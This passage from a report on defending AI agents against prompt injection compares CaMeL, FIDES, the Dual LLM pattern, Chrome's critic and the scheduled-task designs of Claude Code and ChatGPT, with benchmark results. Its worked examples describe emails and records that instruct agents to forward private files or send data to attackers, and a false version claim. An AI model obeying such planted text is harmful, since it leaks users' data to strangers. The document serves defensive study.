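The inbox check has to return something to the owner's chat, but the harness can control its form. Instead of free text, the result can be a few fields with fixed types, or a reference to text that the model in the chat never reads.

### Fields instead of sentences

Suppose the harness accepts only three values from the inbox check: whether anything is urgent (yes or no), the main topic (one of eight), and how many emails need a reply (0 to 255). A choice among *k* options carries log₂ *k* bits, so a report carries at most 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 bits, and there are only 4,096 possible reports. A 300-token summary from a 100,000-token vocabulary can carry almost 5,000 bits. That is enough to include a request to forward the deployment notes, which none of the 4,096 reports contains.

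Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents this way. In each, a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and a privileged agent acts. Only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list may pass from the first to the second:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined agent gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews.
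- **Scheduling.** The quarantined agent turns an email thread into a list of proposed time slots.
- **Fixing bugs.** The quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns a bug category and the numbers of suspicious files and lines. From these, a planner writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks one by returning its number.

The attack success rate fell to zero in all three cases. An attacker who wrote the bug report could still influence the judge's choice, but only among three plans from a planner that never read the report.

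This works only if the types are narrow. At two digits per letter, a 60-digit number could spell out a 30-letter command, although the privileged agent would have to decode it first. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent such tricks, and a developer should also limit the range of every number.

Their threat model excludes false information. A malicious review can't make the shopping agent follow an instruction to buy something else, but it can produce a score of 0, which is an allowed value. One bad score has little effect on the median of many reviews. The inbox assistant has no such protection if a field for "version agreed by the team" allows 2.3 or 2.4 and only the false email mentions a version.

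Fixed fields also leave out whatever the developer didn't anticipate. If the owner asks what a customer wrote, the report can show her only that someone needs a reply.

### References to unread text

Free text can reach the owner without passing through the model that has the tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design with a privileged model, a quarantined model without tools, and a controller, which is ordinary software. If the owner asks for a summary of her latest email, it works like this:

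1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model writes "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2". The controller puts the summary in place of the name on the owner's screen.

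If the email comes from the stranger, the request for the deployment notes reaches only a model that can't send anything. Willison lets the privileged model read the quarantined model's output only when that output is one of a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check and pass on.

The owner has read the summary, but the assistant she is talking to hasn't. If she replies, "Tell him Thursday is fine", the privileged model has to work out what she means from variable names. If she copies a sentence from the summary into the chat, the model treats it as her own words. Willison assumed that text from the user is trustworthy, but he warned that a malicious summary could still persuade her to paste private data into a website. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use.

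It also has a gap that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. The email can't make the privileged model choose a different tool, but it can change the tool's input. If the privileged model uses the quarantined one to get a colleague's address, and the email contains an instruction to return a different address, the privileged model sends the right document to the wrong person without reading the address.

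### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program, in a restricted version of Python, before the system reads any outside content. A special interpreter then runs the program, records which values each new value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

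Suppose the owner writes at eleven, "Send Anna the deployment notes. Her new address is in one of this morning's emails." The stranger's email contains an instruction to give the stranger's address as Anna's. In simplified form, the program would be:

```
emails  = read_inbox(since = "08:00")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Anna's new address?",
                          emails, type = EmailAddress)
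notes   = read_file("deployment-notes")
send_mail(to = address, body = notes)     # policy check fails
```

The quarantined model falls for the instruction and returns the stranger's address, which has the right type. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two labels that the interpreter attaches to every value: its sources, and who may read it. Here they would be:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
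| --- | --- | --- |
| *emails* | outside senders, so untrusted | the owner |
| *address* | *emails*, so untrusted | the owner |
| *notes* | the owner's files, so trusted | the owner and her team |

A policy is a short function that receives the tool call with its labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For this assistant, it could allow *send_mail* if the address comes from the owner or if the recipient already has permission to read the text. The stranger's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter stops the call or asks the owner to approve it.

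The stranger's original instruction to forward the notes fails earlier. If the owner asks only for a summary of her inbox, the program contains no call to *send_mail*, and no email can add one.

The policy would also have stopped the call if the quarantined model had returned Anna's real address, because that address comes from an email too. The owner would have to look at it and decide whether to allow the call.

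Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with phones, where an app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. An assistant gets a different task with every request, so the right permissions keep changing. Reliably deriving them from a request in ordinary language is an unsolved problem.

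### Tasks lost and attacks stopped

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of them. In 22 cases the program didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL blocked at least 17 of the remaining 26 tasks, and probably most of the other nine. Its security rules therefore stopped around a fifth to a quarter of harmless requests. The researchers didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so there is no unprotected score to compare with the 49.

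Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, did compare the two. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under one coordinating agent, and protected each agent with its own CaMeL. They used no policies, so they tested only whether outside text could change the programs. Each percentage comes from 949 attacks:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
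| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduced ordinary performance on another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four others. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool output that it will never read, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding how to use it. The researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

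Giving up those 13 points gets a developer a guarantee about future attacks more than an improvement on known ones. For the newest models, the improvement alone looks too small to justify the loss, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. But those attacks came from a fixed collection, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers do much better when they can adapt. Rewording an email may get it past a scanner or a model's training, but no wording lets it add a call to a program that already exists.

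CaMeL also needs an extra call to the quarantined model whenever the program has to interpret text. Willison notes that this model can be smaller and cheaper than the privileged model, which writes the program. It could run on the owner's computer, so the company providing the privileged model never receives her email.

A run that ends in a blocked call wastes whatever it has already spent. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, therefore checks the program before running it. It translates the program into a model of all the paths it could take, and uses a standard verification tool to look for one that breaks a rule, such as

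whenever the program calls *send_mail*, the address is trusted.

The program for Anna's notes breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT would reject it before reading any email. It would report the violation to the privileged model, which could try again with the address from the owner's contacts. Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies before the program runs. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a file.

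### When one agent instructs another

In the experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the few attacks that got through all did so by turning one agent's data into another agent's instructions.

They demonstrated it with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction didn't change either agent's program, because both treated the records as data. But the coordinating agent's program then inserted the summary into a message to the notification agent that began "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

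An inbox assistant in which a chat agent instructs a separate agent to send mail would have the same problem, even if each agent were secure on its own.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction. Those values travel as variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can use by name but can't read. No attack succeeded with any of the five models. Scores on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

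### Labelling the context

CaMeL fixes its program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the usual loop, in which the model decides on the next step after each result, and adds two labels to the context. One label records whether the text is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Combined text is untrusted if any part is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read one part and Bob, Carol and Dave may read the other, only Bob and Carol may read the combined text.

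A model mixes everything in its input, so the harness has to give each reply the combined label of the whole context. In the owner's shared session, the emails from nine o'clock would make every later reply untrusted. If deployment required a trusted context, the assistant couldn't deploy anything at eleven, even if she asked.

Their system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding only some of the text. If part of a tool's result has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Other parts, such as an email's date, stay visible if the harness marks them as trusted. To get information from hidden text, the model can have a quarantined model answer a question in a fixed format.

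FIDES includes the form of an answer in its label and ranks the forms by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A policy can then allow an action based on an untrusted yes or no but block one based on untrusted free text. For example, to add meetings from the owner's email to her calendar, the model would first check whether any email proposes one. If so, it would have the quarantined model extract the details, then pass them to the calendar tool without reading them.

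Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The middle columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed without attacks:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
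| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

With checks, hiding text recovered some of the loss, but the average was still only 50%, compared with about 84% for the unprotected agent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it acts, did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES instead of 41%. Both models are now old, and the results for CaMeL suggest that newer ones would lose less.

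The zeros depend on how the researchers set up and scored the test. They marked as untrusted only the fields that at least one AgentDojo attack uses, so the labels fitted the attacks. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers excluded them after reading them. One reason they excluded cases was that the attack changed only the wording of a text, not what the agent did. This version of FIDES also didn't restrict the quarantined model's answers to fixed types, so the table doesn't show how well the yes-or-no method works.

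### Wrong values and false claims

These designs limit what a text can make the assistant do. How well they handle the email about version 2.4 depends on what the owner asks:

- **"Which version are we deploying today?"** The privileged model has her remark about 2.3 in its context and doesn't read the email. It answers correctly. But it would also miss a colleague's warning about a bug in 2.3.
- **"What's new in my inbox?"** The quarantined model writes that the team has agreed on 2.4, and the controller displays it. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless, so no policy stops this one. The owner may believe it and then order the deployment herself.
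- **"Deploy the version the team agreed on by email."** The quarantined model returns 2.4, a valid version number. If the policy demands a trusted value, it blocks the deployment, even on a day when the email is right. If it accepts any choice from the list of released versions, the assistant deploys 2.4.

The last case is a problem for any policy that relies on a field carrying little information, because a single bit is enough to select the wrong one of two versions.

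An attacker can also ruin a result without taking control of anything. Costa and colleagues note that an attacker could write an email instructing the quarantined model to return an empty summary. This could hide a real warning from the owner.

### When the text has to decide the plan

If the owner says "Do what Anna asks in her email", the privileged model can't write the program without access to her request. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as ones where the right steps depend on the content of the data. The share is 5% in the workspace set and over 40% in the banking and Slack sets. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design.

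A program can cover some of these cases with branches. The inbox program might alert the owner if the quarantined model labels an email urgent, and file the email otherwise. The email's text determines which branch runs, although it can't create a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of security. That is reasonable here because both branches are harmless, but it would be less reasonable if one of them deployed software.

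The problem grows with the number of branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where windows move, pages load slowly and buttons change. Their programs need roughly ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo's, and about half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run in a given attempt. An attacker who manipulates the screen can mislead the model that reads it, so that the program takes a valid path the attacker prefers. The paper proposes redundant checks of what is on the screen as a defence.

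### Shielding the checker

In Google's Chrome browser, by contrast, the model that plans the work reads the web pages, and a second model that hasn't read them checks each action. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the second model the User Alignment Critic and says the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it.

The planner reads the page and proposes an action, such as putting a T-shirt in the shopping cart. The critic receives only metadata about the action and judges whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, it gives the planner feedback for another attempt. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Claude Code's auto mode shields its checker in a similar way.

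The planner can react to whatever it finds, so this design can handle tasks that CaMeL can't plan in advance, but it gives up the guarantee. A malicious page can still hijack the planner, and the critic is also a model that can misjudge an action. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic directly. An attacker might still reach the critic through the planner if the metadata includes anything the planner wrote after reading the page.

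Chrome therefore also limits the agent to acting on sites relevant to the task. A separate function, also shielded from web content, decides which sites those are. Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message. If a page told the agent to email the deployment notes to a stranger, these barriers would probably stop the email even if the critic approved it.

Google's public descriptions of the critic don't include figures for how well it works. Parker describes an automated system that builds malicious websites to test the agent and measures how often the attacks succeed, but doesn't publish the rates. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", also without data. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious breaches, but this doesn't produce an attack success rate.

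A false value can pass the critic more easily than a hijacked action can. If a browser agent takes the version number from the email about 2.4, the deployment it proposes still fits the owner's request, and the critic can't check where the number came from.

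## Where do current products separate automation from conversation?

In current products, the feature the owner uses to schedule the inbox check mainly determines whether it shares a context with the chat. Claude Code and ChatGPT can both run a prompt on a schedule. Claude Code lets her run it in her open session or in a separate one. ChatGPT ties each task to a chat, and OpenAI doesn't fully explain what a run receives from that chat.

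### Three ways to schedule a task in Claude Code

The simplest way is a command called /loop. If the owner types "/loop 30m" and a prompt to check her inbox, Anthropic describes roughly these steps:

1. Claude turns the interval into a schedule and confirms it.
2. When the check is due, the harness puts the prompt in a queue. If Claude is in the middle of a reply, the prompt waits until the reply is finished. If several checks come due in the meantime, only one runs.
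3. Claude carries out the prompt in the open session. The emails and the report join the owner's conversation, and the model receives them again with her next question.

This is the shared session described in the inbox example. Anthropic starts five-minute tasks 15 seconds early so that each run begins before the prompt cache expires.

Some loops need the conversation. If the user types /loop without a prompt, Claude follows a built-in prompt and starts by continuing any unfinished work from the conversation. It may push code or delete something only if this continues what "the transcript already authorized". A fresh session couldn't apply that rule, because it has no transcript. But the transcript of a shared session may also contain emails, so the model has to distinguish the owner's permission from a stranger's claim that she gave it.

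Recurring loops expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can run. An inbox check scheduled every half hour could still run 336 times in a session left open all week.

Outside text can also enter an open session without a scheduled prompt. Claude can start a background script that sends each line of its output to the session, and the Channels feature lets other systems send in events, such as a failed software test.

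The Claude Desktop app, by contrast, runs each scheduled task in a new session, separate from any the user has open. Anthropic suggests using these tasks for morning briefings drawn from a calendar and an inbox. The form for creating a task allows at most one run an hour, but the user can ask Claude to schedule runs every 30 minutes.

If a Desktop task reads the email about version 2.4 at nine, neither the email nor the task's report appears in the owner's chat at eleven. Both stay in the run's own session, which she can open from the task's history. If she continues the conversation there and asks which version to deploy, the model has the false email in its context but not her remark from Monday.

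Each Desktop task has its own permission mode, but it also allows any action the owner has allowed in her general settings. A run that needs her approval stops until she gives it. To avoid these stops, Anthropic recommends running a new task once by hand and selecting "always allow" for each request. If she allows sending mail this way during a harmless test, the run that later reads the stranger's email may be able to send mail without asking her. She can revoke these approvals on the task's page.

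A scheduled task can change its own prompt only if the user starts the run by hand and approves the change each time. Without this rule, one malicious email could get the task to rewrite its instructions for every later run. But the prompt is also stored in a text file on the user's computer, and edits to that file take effect on the next run, so a run with permission to edit the file might get around the rule.

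The third option is a cloud task, which runs even when the user's computer is off. It can start on a schedule, when another program requests it, or after an event on GitHub. Like Desktop tasks, cloud tasks don't need an open session.

### What does a scheduled task in ChatGPT receive?

ChatGPT users can create a task on the Scheduled page or by asking for one in a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, each task has an associated chat, and the task pauses if the user deletes or archives that chat.

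OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends working out a task in a chat and then scheduling it from the same chat. In its example, ChatGPT uses Gmail and Google Calendar to prepare a brief for each of the day's meetings, with links to the original emails. The user then asks for "the same source-linked briefs" every weekday at nine. The links are a simple provenance label. If the owner's inbox reports had them, she could open the email behind "The team has agreed on 2.4" and see who sent it. The example prompt also includes an instruction not to send messages or change events, but the model might ignore it and would still have the tools to do both.

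A run needs the format of the earlier briefs to produce the same kind. It could get that format from the earlier conversation, or from the task's stored instructions if ChatGPT wrote it there. OpenAI doesn't specify which. Users can share a task as a link that contains the instructions but no chat history, earlier results or memories, and the recipient can schedule a copy. A task can therefore run without the original chat, though tasks may not normally run that way.

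In *Scheduled tasks continue in the same chat*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a respondent who appears to work in the company's support team confirms that scheduled responses continue in the linked conversation. Paul_Lee1, the user who asked about this, complains that the chat fills up with old updates and discussion of the set-up, and that the model sometimes seems to mix in context from earlier runs. The user asks for a setting that would start a new chat for each run. The mixing of context is one user's impression, but it would be expected if the model receives the old updates along with each new question.

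Some ChatGPT tasks monitor a source for changes and notify the user only when something relevant happens. They can use information from earlier runs, so ChatGPT must store some of it. OpenAI warns that a task can use up a plan's allowance even when it posts no update, because the model still does the work. OpenAI doesn't say whether a run without an update adds anything to the linked chat's context, as OpenClaw's heartbeats did before its developers pruned the empty ones.

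It is also unclear how much a scheduled run can use from other conversations. When OpenAI withdrew Pulse, a feature that did research overnight based on a user's past chats and memory, it moved such updates into scheduled tasks. CMOtech reports that users who want something similar must create a daily briefing based on their interests and previous chats. This suggests that a task can draw on previous chats, though OpenAI doesn't confirm it in its guide to scheduled tasks.

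A recurring task in ChatGPT can run at most once an hour, so the owner couldn't schedule a check every 30 minutes. She could instead have ChatGPT respond to each new email in Gmail, with a limit of 30 runs an hour across all her event-triggered tasks. The stranger could then start a run by emailing her. She could prevent this by limiting the trigger to certain senders or subjects, but a run started by a colleague's email might still find the stranger's message if it searched the inbox. If the run tries to send mail and the action requires her approval, the task pauses until she has reviewed it.

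When a user connects a financial account, ChatGPT may create a scheduled task for a weekly finance update without being asked. The user can then pause or delete it.

### ChatGPT agent and its missing memory

OpenAI used to run its browser agent, Operator, on a separate website from ChatGPT. On 17 July 2025, the company built Operator's functions into ChatGPT (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*, 2025). ChatGPT agent could browse, run programs, and read from connected accounts such as Gmail. Users started it from the tools menu of a chat or by typing "/agent".

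ChatGPT agent brought automation into the ordinary chat window, but it launched without ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company turned memory off to keep prompt injections from stealing data stored there, and that it might revisit the decision.

The card's test results help explain the caution. They give the share of cases in which the model resisted planted instructions:

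| What the attack tried to do | Browser | Cases resisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distract the agent with irrelevant instructions or steal data | text | 99.5% |
| Distract the agent with irrelevant instructions or steal data | visual | 95% |
| Steal data already in the conversation's context | visual | 78% |
| Make the agent fetch private data, then steal it | visual | 67% |

Memory would have added personal information to the context, and attacks on data in the context succeeded in 22% of cases. OpenAI based the visual browser tests on scenarios identified by its red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), so the tests were probably harder than browsing most web pages. They also left out the filters and confirmation requests around the model.

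Switching memory off protected only part of the user's data, because the agent could still see the rest of the conversation and read her connected accounts. The last row of the table suggests that private data outside the context was no safer than data already in it. Switching memory off presumably also kept malicious pages from planting memories, although OpenAI gives only theft as its reason.

OpenAI also wanted users to be present for sensitive work. When the agent used its visual browser on a site such as an email account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation, so it couldn't have checked an inbox there while the user was away. OpenAI did let users schedule agent tasks to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, but advised them to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything."

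The memory restriction is weak evidence of how ChatGPT works today, because OpenAI has since retired the agent. OpenAI's page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work and doesn't mention whether the agent ever got access to memory.

### Work and dots

ChatGPT Work is an agent for longer tasks, such as researching a topic or preparing a spreadsheet. Users switch between Work and Chat, which is for quick questions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, Chat and Work conversations are separate but appear in the same list. A Work chat started in a project can use that project's context. Codex, which is for software development, has its own view and history.

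If the owner discusses the deployment in Chat and has Work go through her inbox, the emails stay in the Work chat. But if both chats are in the same project, information from one may reach the other through the project's context. Project-only memory wouldn't prevent this, since it covers both chats. OpenAI doesn't specify in its guide to Work whether the agent uses ChatGPT's general memory, an issue it was so cautious about in 2025.

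On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe each dot as having its own cloud computer. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that users can add new tasks in the same chat window, without needing separate threads, and that context carries over when they move from ChatGPT to Slack. Since late October, some users have also been able to text their dot, which uses the same memory there as in the app.

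A dot without an assignment does background research using the user's connected apps. In this mode it can only read, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app or operate a browser. This restriction would block the stranger's request, but the dot could still pick up the false claim about version 2.4 and mention it in the next conversation.

A dot's assigned tasks run through Codex or ChatGPT Work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Each task might therefore have its own context and return only a result to the conversation, as a subagent does. If so, the tasks would be separate from the conversation even though the user sees a single chat window, and the user wouldn't have to manage the separation. But the background research could still go directly into the dot's memory.

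### The products side by side

In this table, "unspecified" means that the company does not answer the question in its guide to the feature. The entry on where ChatGPT posts scheduled results comes from the forum reply.

| Feature, and when the description applied | Fresh context for each run? | Can a run use the chat's history? | Shared memory? | What returns to the chat | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
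| Claude Code, /loop (late 2026) | no | yes | yes, it is the same session | the whole run | runs in the open session |
| Claude Code, Desktop task (late 2026) | yes | no | unspecified | nothing; the result stays in the run's session | new session, shared files |
| ChatGPT, scheduled task (November 2026) | unspecified | unspecified, but monitoring tasks can use earlier runs | unspecified | updates | one linked chat for each task |
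| ChatGPT Work (October 2026) | yes, in a new Work chat | it can use the project's context | unspecified | nothing; the result stays in the Work chat | the user chooses Chat or Work |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025, now retired) | no, it worked in the user's chat | unspecified | no, off at launch | results, browsing history and screenshots | the user started it in a chat |

The memory column has the most gaps. A Desktop task in Claude Code is otherwise an ordinary session in a folder, so it probably loads the same notes as other sessions there. If it does, a false claim in those notes could end up in the owner's chat.

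### Separate computers, shared text

Several of these products isolate the environment in which an agent works. A dot has its own cloud computer, and OpenAI gives each Codex Cloud task an isolated workspace. Such a sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach, but it doesn't determine which texts the model reads together.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examine this difference in four open-source personal agents. They sorted such agents into four groups and took the one with the most stars on GitHub from each:

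- **OpenClaw**, which aims for many features and easy use
- **IronClaw**, which makes security a main goal
- **Nanobot**, which keeps its code small
- **NemoClaw**, NVIDIA's system for running an existing agent inside a secure environment

They compare the agents with operating systems. On an ordinary computer, each running program is a process with its own memory. If a script runs three programs in a row, the third receives only what the others pass on through a file or another explicit channel.

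None of the four agents has an equivalent for the model's context. When an agent calls several tools in a row, all their results go into the same context, where one tool's output can influence how the model uses the next. For example, a web page could lead the agent to run a harmful command with its next tool. Compaction sometimes removes earlier output, but only by accident, and Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation policy in any of the agents.

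Two of them nevertheless have substantial sandboxes. IronClaw restricts many of its tools to the agent's workspace and a list of approved web addresses. NemoClaw puts the entire agent in a sandbox, filters its network traffic and keeps passwords and keys where the agent can't read them directly. If the owner ran her inbox assistant in NemoClaw, the sandbox would make it harder for the stranger's email to get the assistant to contact an unknown server. But the assistant needs a connection to her mail service, and it could forward the deployment notes through that. The sandbox would do nothing to stop the email about version 2.4.

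Chrome's critic, too, checks only what the agent is about to do and leaves the web page in the planner's context.

Despite this finding, agents such as OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs and heartbeats in their own sessions. But Pirch and colleagues focus on the tools within a single run, and even an isolated inbox check reads the newsletter, the false claim and the stranger's request in one window. They excluded coding agents and hosted assistants, which have more tightly controlled environments, so they didn't test ChatGPT or Claude Code. Anthropic's description of /loop, however, shows that its prompt runs in the shared session.

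Pirch and colleagues suggest imitating process isolation by giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit channels for input and output. The agent could also label each piece of text with its source, or run each skill (a set of instructions for a kind of task) in a fresh context with few permissions. A Claude Code subagent comes close to isolating tool calls this way if the developer restricts its tools, but it covers a whole task rather than a single call.

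Desktop tasks in Claude Code separate the text but share the files, which is the opposite of NemoClaw's gap. By default, a run works directly in the chosen folder, including any changes the user hasn't yet committed to the code's history. For example, the nine o'clock run might read the false email and update a release checklist in that folder to version 2.4. If the owner asks Claude at eleven, in her own session, which version to deploy, Claude opens the checklist and finds the claim in a project file, without the email it came from.

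She could have prevented this with the Worktree option. If the folder is a Git repository, meaning that the program Git tracks its changes, Worktree gives each run its own working copy of the files, so the run would have changed only its own copy of the checklist. Worktree wouldn't help with a /loop check, because that puts the email itself into her session.

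## Why do vendors keep the two together?

OpenClaw's heartbeat and Claude Code's /loop put emails into the owner's chat, even though both products can check email in a separate session. Vendors give two reasons for keeping both in one conversation: background work needs what was said there, and rearranging a context discards cached computation. A third reason, based on one company's experience, is that splitting work between agents makes the results worse, and experiments support this for some tasks. Outsiders can infer two more: existing models and interfaces are built for a single list of messages, and customers find it harder to leave an assistant with one large memory.

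### From talk to action

Suppose the nine o'clock check warns the owner that a server has failed, and she replies, "Restart it, but wait until after the demo." Following that instruction requires knowing which server failed and when the demo is. A shared session keeps the email and the earlier conversation in the same context, so the model can act at once.

OpenClaw used to recommend the heartbeat for inbox checks, partly because the heartbeat has the context of the chat. Zhang and colleagues consider the shared session a security flaw, but they still think the default makes sense for a product because a heartbeat is supposed to bring important news into the conversation.

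Anthropic describes a similar need in the other direction. A user who has asked Claude to fix failing tests may add, while Claude is still running tools, that the changelog needs updating too. The harness can insert this message after the next tool result, so that Claude adds it to the current work instead of switching to a new request. If the work ran in a separate context, the harness or the model in the chat would first have to decide where to send the message.

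But very little text has to pass between the automation and the conversation in these examples. The model in the chat needs a report that names the server to restart, not the 40,000 tokens of email around it. The check needs the owner's current plans to judge what is urgent, and those fit into a brief. The difficulty is choosing what to include. If the owner sets up a job in a chat, OpenClaw gives that job a limited part of the conversation, taken from the end, and by Tuesday morning this may no longer include what she said on Monday.

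Continuity is therefore a good reason to pass selected text in both directions, but it doesn't require keeping the newsletter in the chat. The owner can also see one thread while the harness uses several contexts, as OpenAI's dots may already do.

### Cognition's case for one context

Yan (2025) argues in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that dividing a task between contexts makes the work worse. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In the essay's main example, an agent building a copy of the game Flappy Bird gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands its task and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the mismatched parts.

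Copying the original request into both briefs wouldn't reliably solve this. In a real product, the request usually comes out of a long conversation, and any detail in it could affect what the request means. Yan therefore tells developers to share an agent's full history, not just single messages. Even then, two subagents working at the same time each make unstated choices, such as a visual style, that aren't in the other's context.

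Coding products had already run into a small version of this problem. In 2024 many of them had a large model describe a change in words and a small model carry it out. Slight ambiguities in the description led to wrong edits, and a single model now usually does both.

Yan defaults to one agent that works through the task in order, within one continuous context. When the history gets too long, another model compresses it, which Yan admits is hard to get right.

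The argument is weaker for an inbox check, which mostly reads messages and has no second worker whose choices it could contradict. Yan allows for such cases, describing Claude Code's subagents at the time as a deliberately simple design. They usually only answered a well-defined question, and their searches stayed out of the main history.

### Anthropic's research agents

A day after Yan's essay appeared, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts several subagents, each of which searches in its own context window and returns condensed findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. For example, it could list the board members of all the information technology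 companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

Much of the gain may have come from doing more work, so this doesn't show that the separate windows caused it. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On a public test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Separate windows do make the extra work possible, because a single agent's window would eventually fill up.

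The two companies disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems are a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, as in most coding. Its subagents also misunderstood short briefs. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded with longer briefs that gave a goal, an output format, suggested tools and sources, and clear limits.

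A good brief didn't help when plans changed mid-task, because the lead agent waited for its subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked. If the inbox's owner wrote "Skip anything from recruiters" during a long search, a system like this could apply her request only after the search finished.

Cognition later adopted some separation itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) recommends having one agent make all the changes while others contribute advice. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. Cognition found that the reviewer works best with none of the coding agent's context. Yan attributes this partly to the shorter input and partly to the reviewer's freedom to question an unsafe instruction from the user. The coding agent then uses the conversation to decide which findings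 to act on.

Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the context, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The arrangement would still suit the inbox. A model with a clean context window could read the mail, and the model in the chat, whose context includes the owner's remark about version 2.3, could decide what to do about the report.

### Which tasks gain from separate agents?

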